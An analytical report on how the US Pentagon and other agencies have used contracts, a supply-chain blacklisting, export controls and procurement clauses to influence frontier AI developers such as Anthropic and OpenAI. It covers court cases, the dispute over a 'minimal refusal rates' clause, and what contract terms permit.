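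Companies also respond to what a customer might buy later. Anthropic told a court that its public-sector business had quadrupled between December 2025 and January 2026, and that it expected this business to reach annual sales of multiple billions of dollars within five years. That growth is a good reason to assign engineers to the Pentagon's requests, but a weaker reason to change a product that brings in more than $60 billion a year from other customers.

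### Exclusion from the supply chain

The Pentagon also has influence over companies it doesn't pay directly, because its contractors are among their customers and suppliers. In February 2026, after Anthropic refused to drop two limits on military use of its models, Hegseth announced he would designate it a "supply-chain risk". He also said that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with Anthropic. The formal designation was narrower, and according to Anthropic it covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts.

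The broad version would have been far more damaging because Anthropic relies on Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which all sell cloud services to the Pentagon. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through their online marketplaces, Nolan reports. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports that it also owes the three companies at least $269 billion for computing power. If Hegseth had made them choose between Anthropic and the Pentagon, the Pentagon could have cut off nearly half of Anthropic's sales and much of its computing power, despite providing only a fraction of a percent of its revenue. The cloud companies might have fought such an order, since Anthropic is a very large customer.

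In court filings in March 2026, Anthropic's executives estimated how much Pentagon blacklisting could cost the company. The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation* summarises the filings, and The Times of India's *Anthropic takes US government to court* reproduces much of the declaration by the chief financial officer, Krishna Rao.

| What customers do | Anthropic's estimate |
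|---|---|
| The Pentagon ends existing and expected contracts | More than $150 million in annual recurring revenue lost |
| Customers stop using Claude in Pentagon work only | Hundreds of millions of dollars of 2026 revenue at risk |
| Defence contractors and other customers dependent on the Pentagon avoid Anthropic altogether | 50 to 100 percent of revenue from those customers lost |
| Customers across the business react, weighted by how likely each is to read the ban broadly | 2026 revenue lower by "multiple billions of dollars" |

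If "multiple billions" means at least $2 billion, Anthropic expected to lose at least 13 times as much in total as it would lose from the Pentagon's own contracts. Some of the damage came from companies with little connection to defence. The ban disrupted negotiations worth a total of about $180 million with financial institutions, and one financial technology customer halved a $10 million contract. More than 100 business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it.

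Rao also described a spiral in which a company that loses customers loses investors too, then loses more customers because it can't raise money. By then Anthropic had sold about $5 billion worth of services in total and raised more than $60 billion, so it depended on investors' confidence.

These estimates are probably on the high side. The executives gave them to support a request for an emergency court order, which required showing that the harm would be serious and hard to reverse. The court granted the order on 26 March, about four weeks after Hegseth's announcement, so nobody saw the full effect of a ban. The spiral that Rao feared did not happen. Anthropic made roughly as much in the third quarter as in the first half of the year, and in October it was reportedly seeking a valuation of at least $1.5 trillion. Growth that fast could still have hidden a few billion dollars in lost sales.

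SpaceX's conduct also suggests that not all contractors read the ban broadly. A fifth of its 2025 revenue came from US government agencies, according to Washington Technology's *SpaceX's S-1 lays out its government work and market ambitions* (2026), yet it rents computers to Anthropic for 150 times the Pentagon award's maximum annual payment.

### The June 2026 export controls

The Commerce Department made the government's most direct intervention in a civilian product. On 12 June 2026, days after Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using the two models. The order covered citizens of allied countries and even Anthropic's foreign employees, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026). Anthropic couldn't reliably sort users by nationality, so it disabled both models for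 everyone.

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington to argue against the order. The Commerce Department lifted it on 30 June after the company agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, and access began to return the next day. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* notes that it was not immediately clear which assurances had changed officials' minds.

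Anthropic continued to sell its older models, so it lost only part of its sales during those 19 days. But at its third-quarter pace, it took in about $185 million a day, so even a 5 percent cut in sales for 19 days would cost it about $175 million, well above the most the Pentagon award could pay in a year. The company warns investors in its prospectus that similar actions could follow, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

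The episode shows that the government can take a civilian model off the market within days. It is much weaker evidence of military influence, because a civilian department gave the order and cited security concerns. No public account suggests that the Pentagon wanted the models to behave differently.

The Pentagon itself has threatened a more intrusive measure. In February, Hegseth told Anthropic that he might invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government direct companies to meet defence needs, to force the company to supply its models without restrictions. The US District Court for the Northern District of California pointed out that this would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security, while the alternative threat was to ban it as a danger. Hegseth didn't invoke the act, and it is unclear whether it would let the government make a developer retrain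 a model.

### Clearances and early access

Some of the Pentagon's leverage comes from things that companies can't get elsewhere. A developer needs security clearance to work on classified projects, and Anthropic's clearance took 18 months of vetting. That is a long time in this industry; Anthropic's revenue grew more than tenfold in roughly that period. A company that falls out with the Pentagon risks losing its clearance, and would also lose the mission briefings and test data that come with the contracts.

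However, the government depends on the developers. In April 2026, less than two months after the president told every agency to stop using Anthropic's products, the company briefed senior officials at several agencies on an earlier version of Mythos before letting outsiders use it. It later gave government partners access and helped to secure critical software at no charge to national security customers. By mid-April, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had reportedly begun to deploy Mythos.

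Early access lets officials ask for changes before a model is released to the public. They could ask for an agent that works longer without approval, but the known discussions about Mythos concerned cybersecurity.

The Pentagon's leverage also depends on how easily it can switch suppliers. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that he had many other vendors, none of which had raised the same concerns as Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reported that by mid-June the department said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models. Competition between developers therefore makes the Pentagon's threat to leave credible, even though each developer would lose little if it did.

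### Buying power and state power

A buyer has power over a company because it can take its money elsewhere. A state can also ban a product, compel a sale or frighten a company's other customers, even if it buys nothing. The two kinds of power lead to different expectations about how developers will behave.

If the Pentagon's leverage comes only from its purchases, developers would build what civilian customers ask for and put military requests into separate versions. They would also turn down military terms that would lose them civilian sales or staff, and the companies with the largest civilian businesses would find this easiest. If state power matters more than purchases, developers would try to please officials even when the contracts are trivial. They would also become more accommodating after the government punished a competitor, even if they had no military contracts themselves.

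Anthropic's behaviour fits parts of both accounts. It gave up most of its restrictions on Pentagon use but kept the two it cared about most, saying that no "intimidation or punishment" would change its position on them. It could afford to lose the contracts, as the first account predicts. But it held out against a threat to its wider business too, so state power doesn't guarantee obedience. In June, by contrast, it agreed to security commitments within three weeks. The order had already removed its best products from the market, and better security didn't conflict with its principles the way autonomous weapons did.

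Google's decision to accept the Pentagon's later terms is harder to explain by the money at stake. Its award was worth about 0.03 percent of Alphabet's revenue, so it could easily have refused. Google may have feared the government, but its executives may also have wanted the work or agreed with the Pentagon's position.

Government agencies bought about $3.7 billion of services from SpaceX in 2025, mostly unrelated to AI, and the company describes good relations with them as critical in its prospectus. The Pentagon could therefore use orders for rockets and satellites to put pressure on SpaceX's AI business, xAI, which makes Grok. This gives xAI more reason than its competitors to accept military terms, although Elon Musk, who controls SpaceX, may favour those terms anyway.

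Government power explains contract terms and model releases better than it explains how models work. Threats are most useful when the demand is simple and officials can check whether the company has met it, as with signing a clause or shutting off a model. How often a civilian coding agent should stop for approval depends on many small design decisions, and the Pentagon gains little from dictating them for products it doesn't use. It can ask for what it wants in its own version. The government's known threats and orders up to late 2026 sought looser limits on military use and tighter control over who could use the newest models. Neither requires civilian agents to act with less human approval.

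## What the Pentagon's contracts with frontier developers ask for

The Pentagon has been more specific about what it wants from frontier developers' models in its contracts than in its threats. These contracts are recent. At the start of 2024, OpenAI's and Meta's usage policies still banned military use, and Google still had a pledge not to build AI for weapons.

| Date | Company | What it did |
|---|---|---|
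| January 2024 | OpenAI | Removed its ban on "military and warfare" uses |
| November 2024 | Meta | Let US defence agencies and their contractors use Llama, a model that anyone can download |
| November 2024 | Anthropic | Began offering Claude to US intelligence and defence agencies through Palantir and Amazon |
| December 2024 | OpenAI | Agreed to work with Anduril on defences against drones |
| February 2025 | Google | Dropped its pledge on weapons and surveillance |
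| June 2025 | Anthropic | Announced Claude Gov, a set of models for national security agencies |
| June and July 2025 | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI | Accepted Pentagon awards worth up to $200 million each |
| February 2026 | OpenAI | Agreed to put its models on classified networks |
| May 2026 | Eight companies, including Google, OpenAI and SpaceX | Made agreements covering two kinds of classified network |

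Google's pledge followed a staff protest against Project Maven, which led to the targeting system that the Army corps later used. More than 3,000 employees signed a letter asking the company to cancel the project, according to Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026). OpenAI relaxed its rules by deleting the ban from a policy that covered all its customers, while Meta kept its ban but made an exception for the US government. Neither change affected how the companies' models respond to civilians.

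The May 2026 agreements with eight companies cover Pentagon networks at Impact Levels 6 and 7. Level 6 networks hold information classified up to secret (Federal News Network, *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI*, 2026), and Level 7 networks hold more sensitive material. Some of the companies mainly supply chips or computing. The Pentagon says the agreements allow "lawful operational use", which is similar to the "any lawful use" terms at the centre of its dispute with Anthropic.

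### The 2025 awards

The CDAO announced the four awards on 14 July 2025, although OpenAI had received its award in June. All four are agreements to build prototypes. According to Calibre Defence's *Anthropic awarded DoD agreement for frontier AI*, such agreements use a simpler process to attract companies that don't usually work in defence. An OpenAI spokesperson told DefenseScoop that the project was "structured to lead into a potential follow-on production agreement", so a successful prototype could be followed by a much larger order.

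The $200 million figure is a ceiling, and the recorded sums are much smaller. HigherGov, a database of government contracts, lists OpenAI's agreement as worth up to $1,999,999, about 1 percent of the announced value, and Anthropic's as worth one dollar less. These records probably count only what the Pentagon committed at the start. When the Pentagon extended OpenAI's agreement by a year, to June 2027, the recorded value rose by a dollar. Poulson's *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed* identifies a separate $3.5 million contract with the military's cyberwarfare command as OpenAI's largest public payout from the federal government. Classified payments could be larger. At its third-quarter pace in 2026, Anthropic took in $2 million about every 16 minutes, so if the public figures are anywhere near complete, the awards gave the Pentagon even less financial leverage than the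 ceiling suggests.

Albon reported that the Pentagon didn't specify which missions these prototypes would support. OpenAI's spokesperson said the applications were "yet to be determined" and could include all of the company's services, as long as any use followed its usage policies, which at the time still prohibited developing or using weapons. The Washington Times' *OpenAI scores $200 million contract* reports that the award was the first under the OpenAI for Government programme, which was to offer custom models for national security and information about the company's future plans.

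DefenseScoop also asked how the Pentagon had checked, before making the awards, that the models were safe enough for military use. A defence official replied that the department would assess the models' opportunities and risks during prototyping. So at least some of the testing came after the Pentagon had chosen its suppliers, which supports AI Now's complaint that the department holds AI to a lower standard than other equipment.

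### The released contracts

In September 2026 The Intercept published findings from more than 400 pages of contract documents, which it had sued for under the Freedom of Information Act. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology helped with the lawsuit and posts the documents on its website. They include the 2025 agreements and later amendments, but the government blacked out much of the text.

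All four developers agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". Their contracts also include a section on information sharing, under which they brief officials on how well their models perform and how they expect AI to develop, and comment on the Pentagon's plans for adopting AI. Their engineers and policy experts also join tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through an imagined crisis. Google also agreed to lead seminars on responsible AI and to report on how American adversaries use AI.

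Much of this advice concerns technology the developers already have or are planning anyway, as one would expect if commerce leads AI development. Advising the Pentagon also gives them influence over their customer. The contracts call for the developers to forecast the risks of their own future models, so that the Pentagon can "avoid strategic surprise". Khlaaf told The Intercept that this is a conflict of interest, because companies tend to stress risks that help their business, such as an arms race. Khlaaf would prefer independent assessment. If the Pentagon bases its requirements on these forecasts, some apparent military demand may have started as a developer's sales pitch.

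In return for this advice, the developers can receive briefings and military benchmarks, which are sets of test problems for comparing models. According to the contracts, the exchange should allow "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" for work such as intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems.

This phrase is the best evidence in the documents that the Pentagon wants to influence the models themselves, but its meaning is uncertain. "Autonomous systems" could refer to drones or to software agents. "Refinement" could mean retraining a public model, training a separate copy, or rewriting the instructions a model receives. The phrase also describes a hoped-for result of the exchange rather than an obligation to deliver a particular change.

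Later versions of the contracts added deliverables, but the government redacted the descriptions, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. OpenAI's amendment of 27 February 2026 covers classified networks and places engineers with military staff. The government redacted all the text in its "System Oversight" section.

The documents that The Intercept received on Google and xAI contain no oversight section. That may mean OpenAI negotiated more protection, but in September 2026 The Intercept was still waiting for the other companies' classified-network agreements, which could include such a section.

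### The dispute over "minimal refusal rates"

One of the released documents, a version of the contract labelled P00003, lists "Testing, Evaluation, and Refinement of OpenAI Mission Models" among the things OpenAI had to deliver. It defines mission models as ones that "are designed for national security use cases and have minimal refusal rates". The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* describes the argument that followed over whether OpenAI had agreed to this.

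The Intercept had asked the Pentagon for only final, signed contracts, not drafts, and none of the documents it received was marked as a draft. A separate document, signed by OpenAI and the government on 6 February 2026, indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to an expanded version, P00003. When The Intercept asked whether the document with the clause was the final agreement, a Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon confirmed that it was the signed version.

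Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation and said the Pentagon needed more time to investigate. Trevor Tiedeman, an assistant to the under secretary for research and engineering, then suggested the document might be a draft, but was unsure what it was or why the Pentagon had released it. Tiedeman promised a full explanation but later stopped replying. Days later, the lawyer said the document "was not the final version" and that the correct one would follow, without giving a date.

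OpenAI says it never agreed to the clause. Its spokesperson, Nate Evans, said the document appears to be an earlier draft proposed by the Pentagon, which took the language out after OpenAI rejected it. OpenAI didn't give The Intercept the full contract. A Pentagon spokesperson, Jacob Bliss, said the phrase "does not appear in any active Department of War contract with OpenAI".

OpenAI's denial is broader than the Pentagon's. Bliss's wording would still be true if the two sides had signed the clause on 6 February and replaced it three weeks later, whereas Evans's would not. The 27 February version keeps the heading about mission models, but the government blacked out all the text beneath it. (The Intercept is also suing OpenAI over its use of copyrighted articles, so neither side is a neutral party.)

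OpenAI's account is plausible, since contracts go through many drafts and government offices do release the wrong files. It also fits OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which said months before the dispute became public that the company was not providing models with "guardrails off" and kept full control of its safety stack. However, a model can have safety training and still refuse much less often than the public version. The signed final version of P00003 would settle whether OpenAI's account is right.

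Even by OpenAI's account, the Pentagon asked for a model that rarely refuses. Khlaaf thinks "minimal refusal" probably means few or no safeguards. A milder interpretation is that the Pentagon wanted to remove refusals that make sense for the public but get in the way of ordinary military work. The consumer version of ChatGPT declined when The Intercept asked it to help prioritise targets for drone strikes. An air force planner might call that refusal a malfunction, though people who oppose AI in targeting would want to keep it.

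Refusals also matter more for agents than for chatbots. Suppose a model refuses 1 percent of the time, and an agent has to call it 100 times to complete a task. If refusals are independent, the agent has only a 37 percent chance of finishing without one. Reducing the refusal rate to 0.1 percent raises that chance to 90 percent. A staff officer who is watching can rephrase a refused request, but an agent working overnight may stop. A buyer who wants agents to run unsupervised therefore has a reason to want fewer refusals, even if all its requests are harmless. A bank that runs agents overnight has the same problem, and would press developers to fix it even if the Pentagon did not.

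The clause called for models designed for national security, not for changes to ChatGPT. If OpenAI had accepted it, the most direct result would have been a separate military version.

### Claude Gov

In June 2025, Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* introduced a custom set of models that agencies "at the highest level of U.S. national security" were already using. According to the announcement, the models "refuse less when engaging with classified information", understand intelligence and defence documents better, have stronger skills in languages and dialects that matter for national security, and are better at interpreting cybersecurity data.

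The change in refusals has an innocent explanation. A public model cannot verify whether a user who submits a document marked "secret" is an analyst with clearance or someone who stole it, so declining is reasonable. On a classified network, everyone with access has clearance and nearly every document carries such a marking, so a model that kept declining would be useless without making anyone safer.

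Anthropic says Claude Gov went through the same safety testing as its other models. It could have done so and still refuse less often if the tests focus on dangers such as help with biological weapons and the change affects only how it handles classified documents. But Anthropic's announcement doesn't give refusal rates, and outsiders can't measure them because only people working in classified environments can use Claude Gov.

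Other descriptions of the government models are less reassuring. Reason cites a report in The Verge that they have "looser guardrails". It adds that Anthropic hasn't published a modified constitution (the document that sets out the values it wants Claude to follow) for them. In February 2026, OpenAI said that other developers, which it didn't name in that passage, had "reduced or removed their safety guardrails" for national security work and relied mainly on usage policies. OpenAI was defending its own contract against comparisons with Anthropic's. There is less to compare for xAI, which has published very little about the values behind even its public models, according to a researcher Reason interviewed.

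Claude Gov is the clearest known case of a frontier developer changing a model's behaviour for military and intelligence customers. Anthropic says it built the models from those customers' direct feedback. Thiyagu Ramasamy, who ran Anthropic's public-sector business, said in Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus* (2025) that the models were "custom-built" for national security. Anthropic limited access to the same customers, which shows that a developer can keep such a change away from civilians. A developer that has already built a separate version also has less reason to loosen the public one.

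### How military work could reach civilian models

The Intercept doesn't report any clause that requires a developer to change a public model. Military work could still affect civilian models through training data, evaluations or staff.

Calibre Defence reports that Anthropic planned to fine-tune or further train its prototypes on Pentagon data. This normally produces a separate copy of the model, so the data would affect the models civilians use only if Anthropic also trained a public model on it. For unclassified data, whether that happens depends partly on who owns the data and the improvements made with it. Business Law Today describes the Pentagon's strategies for acquiring such rights as "conflicted".

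Unclassified use could provide a lot of feedback. The War Department said in May 2026 that more than 1.3 million people had used GenAI.mil in five months, writing tens of millions of prompts and deploying hundreds of thousands of agents. If the number of prompts was 50 million, the average user wrote about 38. That total would be plenty for learning which reports military staff ask agents to write and where the agents fail, but probably too few prompts to stand out among those of hundreds of millions of civilians, unless military staff ask for things that civilians rarely request.

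Military evaluations could affect civilian models even if no military data entered training. Suppose a developer has two candidates for its next public model, and they score equally well on civilian tests. On a military benchmark that measures how long an agent can plan supply deliveries without help, one scores 74 and the other 71. If the developer releases the first because of that score, the military's test has affected which model civilians get, although neither model was trained on it. The contracts' information-sharing terms seem to allow this, but no public document shows a developer choosing between models by their military scores.

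Military evaluations could also make civilian models more cautious. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which studies dangerous uses of the company's models, has examined whether AI could help with intelligence, targeting and the design of conventional weapons. It points out that improving any step of the kill chain has usually taken skilled analysts or engineers. If tests showed that the public Claude could replace them, Anthropic might train it to refuse more of these requests. Pentagon experts could help design better tests, and Calibre Defence says Anthropic's agreement involves defence experts in anticipating how adversaries might misuse AI. But Anthropic has its own reasons to study misuse and might have run the tests anyway.

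Staff are the best documented of these routes, at least for OpenAI. The company places engineers with military staff, and says its safety and alignment researchers will also be involved and "help improve systems over time". It doesn't say whether "systems" means only the military's version. These researchers may also work on civilian models, and could apply unclassified lessons there.

Staff can also carry attitudes about human approval from military to civilian work. OpenAI's principles for national security partnerships require people to make informed decisions about the conditions in which a system operates, including what targets it may engage, where and for how long. The principles state that appropriate human judgment "does not require a human decision on every discrete system action". They also say that OpenAI's decisions on particular projects will build up a body of precedent, and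 that it will share what it learns within the company, subject to legal and security limits. An engineer who has learned to set boundaries for a military agent and let it work within them could easily design a civilian agent the same way.

The same document warns that human reviewers may defer to a system or lack the time to assess its output. Where that risk is significant, OpenAI says it should design tools that make it practical for people to review a system, intervene and shut it down. A hospital could use those tools too, but the principles apply only to national security and law enforcement, and programmers had their own reasons for wanting to approve fewer steps. Military influence would be easier to establish if OpenAI cited its military work when it changed the approval rules for a civilian product.

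Two of the blacked-out passages could show how far OpenAI keeps its military work separate. The text on mission models might show whether "refinement" means training a separate copy or doing work that feeds into later public models. The oversight section might specify who can change the safeguards and whether those changes apply only to the military's version. Google's and xAI's equivalent terms for classified networks were still missing altogether when The Intercept published its findings.

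## Contract terms that stop developers from restricting use

The classified-network contracts are still mostly secret, but the policy behind them is public. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth sent senior officials a six-page AI strategy that specified which terms to demand from developers.

### The January memo

The Department of War strategy tells officials to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". It gives the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment 180 days, until 8 July 2026, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. It also tells the CDAO to get vendors' latest models to military users within 30 days of public release, and makes this "a primary procurement criterion" for future purchases.

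A model can still refuse requests under an "any lawful use" clause. The demand for models free from usage policy constraints is more ambiguous. Developers train their models to follow their usage policies, so an official could take the demand to exclude any model that refuses lawful requests. The Pentagon asked OpenAI for "minimal refusal rates" around the same time, which fits that interpretation.

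Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) interprets "any lawful use" as holding military AI to the same legal standard as any other use of force, with no higher standard for autonomy. But the Pentagon's strategy doesn't rescind its existing policy on human control, and the article warns that commanders may interpret that policy differently or ignore it.

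The 30-day rule could affect the models themselves, because it leaves little time to make a separate military version. Suppose a developer releases a model to the public and then needs six weeks to train and test a military variant. The variant will be ready on day 42, 12 days late, not counting the time needed to approve it for a secure network. The developer could start 12 days earlier, while its engineers are still finishing the public model. It could also delay the public release by 12 days, since the 30 days start at release, but civilians would then get the model later because of the military. The easiest solution is to skip the variant and give the military the public model with different instructions and filters, which take days to change rather than weeks.

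That solution gives the Pentagon an interest in how the public model behaves. If military staff complain that it refuses ordinary requests, and new instructions don't help, the developer can go back to making variants or train its next public model to refuse less. This pressure would be strongest on a developer that ships one model to everyone. However, the rule is only a criterion for comparing bids, and a company that earns a fraction of a percent of its revenue from the Pentagon can accept a lower score. Anthropic had also built Claude Gov as a separate set of models before the rule existed. The rule makes shared models more likely, but civilian customers will have more influence than the Pentagon over how often those models refuse.

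### Why Anthropic refused

Anthropic had already relaxed its terms for national security customers. But it still prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises an appeals court's account of the dispute. On 24 February Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until 27 February to accept an "all lawful uses" term. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

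Anthropic said that AI is not yet reliable enough for safe use in autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Better models could remove the objection to weapons but would strengthen the objection to surveillance, because they would make it easier to monitor a whole population.

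Hegseth argued that a supplier's restrictions could compromise military operations. The appeals judges who later sided with him wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and making important operations fail. At a July hearing, Justice Department lawyers said AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon can't evaluate them as it would hardware, according to Huamani (2026), in *Judge*. On that reasoning, a buyer has to trust that the supplier hasn't built its objections into the model.

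This is a reasonable concern about refusals but a weaker argument against a written limit, because removing the limit from a contract doesn't change whether the model will refuse a request or shut down. The concern also applies to OpenAI, the supplier the Pentagon chose instead. OpenAI says its agreement lets it run and update its own safety filters, which could also interrupt a military operation.

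The government punished Anthropic after the deadline, and OpenAI made its own deal within hours. On 3 March, Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in Pentagon systems "presents a significant supply chain risk". On 6 March, the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products "as soon as practical" and within 180 days. Six months is a long time to keep using software from a company suspected of sabotage, although replacing it on classified networks is slow.

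### The two court cases

Hegseth had designated Anthropic a risk under two different laws, and the company challenged the designations in separate courts.

| | Case in San Francisco | Case in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| What Anthropic challenged | One designation, Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors | The other designation, under a 2018 law on supply-chain security |
| Ruling | Anthropic won on 27 August 2026 | Anthropic lost 2–1 on 25 September 2026 |
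| Was it retaliation? | Yes | No |

In March, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco blocked the designation and Trump's ban while the case continued. At the July hearing, she said the record had "gotten worse for the government". In her final ruling in August, she wrote that officials had acted from "a desire to make a public example out of Anthropic" for criticising them, and that neither the Constitution nor the law they had used allowed this. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* reports that Lin also noted that the Pentagon had kept seeking work with Anthropic after the designation, which she found inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage.

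In September Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk". His statement could be true without defying Lin's decision, because the Washington court had not yet ruled on the other designation. The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* nevertheless presents the statement as contradicting that decision.

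Later that month the Washington court upheld the designation. Two of the three judges found that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk, and that it was reasonable to do so after Anthropic refused to allow certain uses. They rejected the claim of retaliation. The third judge, Karen Henderson, dissented.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the same three judges or the full court to reconsider the ruling. In its petition, Anthropic argues that the ruling gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Anthropic also says Hegseth skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress requires. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticises the judges for basing key parts of the decision on a dictionary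 when Congress itself described the threats the law was meant to address.

On 20 November, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full D.C. Circuit would probably rehear Anthropic's case. Morse cited three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive. This is a small sample, and it includes only cases the court had already agreed to rehear, so it doesn't show how often the court agrees to do so.

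If the ruling stands, the Pentagon can treat a supplier's refusal of a contract term as a security risk without showing that the supplier intends harm. Anthropic argues that this exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Developers who sell to the military therefore have a strong reason to accept its terms. They have much less reason to change their terms for other customers, because they can allow the Pentagon "any lawful use" and keep every restriction in their commercial policies.

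### What OpenAI's terms rule out

OpenAI published part of its agreement with the Pentagon on 28 February. The Pentagon may use OpenAI's system "for all lawful purposes", consistent with applicable law, operational requirements and established safety protocols. The system may not direct autonomous weapons on its own "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". It also may not make other high-stakes decisions that require a person's approval under the same rules.

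The limit on weapons applies only if some other rule already requires human control:

| What the model does | Does the limit on weapons rule it out? |
|---|---|
| Directs a weapon alone where a rule requires human control | Yes |
| Directs a weapon alone where no rule requires it | No |
| Recommends targets to an officer, who chooses | No, because the model isn't directing the weapon independently |
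| Directs a weapon alone after the Pentagon repeals a rule requiring human control | Disputed |

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" and allows weapons that choose their own targets. If human judgment in designing and launching such a weapon doesn't count as "human control", OpenAI's limit may cover very few cases. Anthropic's limit prohibited the use regardless of what the Pentagon's policy allowed.

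The dispute in the last row is about which version of the law and policy applies. OpenAI says the contract refers to the rules "as they exist today", so its system must meet current standards even if the government later weakens them. When someone asked on social media whether "applicable law" meant the law at signing or at the time of use, Katrina Mulligan, who leads OpenAI's national security partnerships, replied that the company had intended the law at signing.

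Howard and Versweyveld (2026), who founded Virgil Law, argue in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* that the published text doesn't fix the law at a particular date. They say that American courts normally judge whether a use is lawful under the law in force when it happens. The contract cites the weapons directive by its date, 25 January 2023, which is the best evidence for OpenAI's view. But Howard and Versweyveld, who is an expert on contracts, point out that the sentence citing the directive only describes the testing it requires and doesn't make it part of the contract. Parties who want to fix the law at a particular date can include a "freezing clause", and the published text has none.

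Howard and Versweyveld's court cases are less convincing than their analysis of the wording. In one, a railway gave a couple free lifetime passes in 1871, Congress banned free passes in 1906, and the Supreme Court ruled in 1911 that the couple could no longer enforce the deal. The case shows that a new ban overrides an old contract. But OpenAI's critics worry about the government loosening its rules, and if it did, the Pentagon could still legally keep a promise to follow a stricter, older policy. A 1996 case about savings banks is more relevant. According to Howard and Versweyveld, the Supreme Court held that a contract requiring the banks to obey "all applicable statutes" included future statutes.

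Other experts they quote also think the terms restrict little. Charlie Bullock of LawAI says the only real limit beyond the law is the Pentagon's own policies, which it can change "whenever it wants". Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, endorsed a comment by Leo Gao, an OpenAI employee, who called the additional wording "window dressing". This may soon matter in practice, because Trump ordered the Pentagon in June to update the directive the contract cites.

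OpenAI responds that it relies on more than the contract's wording, including its safety stack, its staff with security clearance, and its provision of the models only through the cloud. These measures may give it more control than the contract does, since its software could block a use that the contract permits. The published terms don't explain what would happen if the Pentagon objected. OpenAI also says it could end the agreement if the government broke the terms, but as critics read them, using the system under a newly loosened policy wouldn't break them.

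OpenAI obtained firmer wording on surveillance than on weapons. On 2 March it announced an addition that prohibits "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring of U.S. persons or nationals", including with personal data bought from commercial sellers. The words "deliberate" and, elsewhere in the addition, "intentionally" may exclude information that the military collects by accident. But the addition names the conduct it prohibits, whereas the limit on weapons depends on rules that the Pentagon can rewrite. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement to use OpenAI's services.

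OpenAI had asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company. Similar language then spread quickly among military suppliers when eight companies, including OpenAI, made the May agreements for "lawful operational use".

### The clause for civilian agencies

The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for agencies across the federal government, made the clearest attempt to extend such language beyond the military. On 6 March 2026, the day the Pentagon ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products, GSA issued a draft clause for AI contracts. The clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have given agencies a licence to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" and overridden any conflicting commercial terms.

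The GSA draft went further on refusals than OpenAI's published terms. Under the draft, an AI system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of the vendor's discretionary policies. The draft explicitly didn't require vendors to retrain a model or alter its weights, so they would have had to change its instructions and filters instead. Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause* lists this override of vendors' safety policies among the provisions likely to matter most.

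After industry objected, GSA published a revision of the clause on 17 June that dropped the "any lawful" licence and the rule against refusals. The new licence covered only the purposes of each contract and the features available commercially (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*). According to Covington's *Inside Government Contracts*, GSA announced a final version on 28 September, and it took effect on 19 October.

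The final clause still overrides a vendor's conflicting policies and terms of service, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an October 2026 alert from the law firm Wiley. But it also requires vendors to tell the government within seven days about a material change that weakens a model's safety guardrails (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology called the final terms "a significant improvement" but worried that officials could still use the clause's language on accuracy to put political pressure on vendors (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*).

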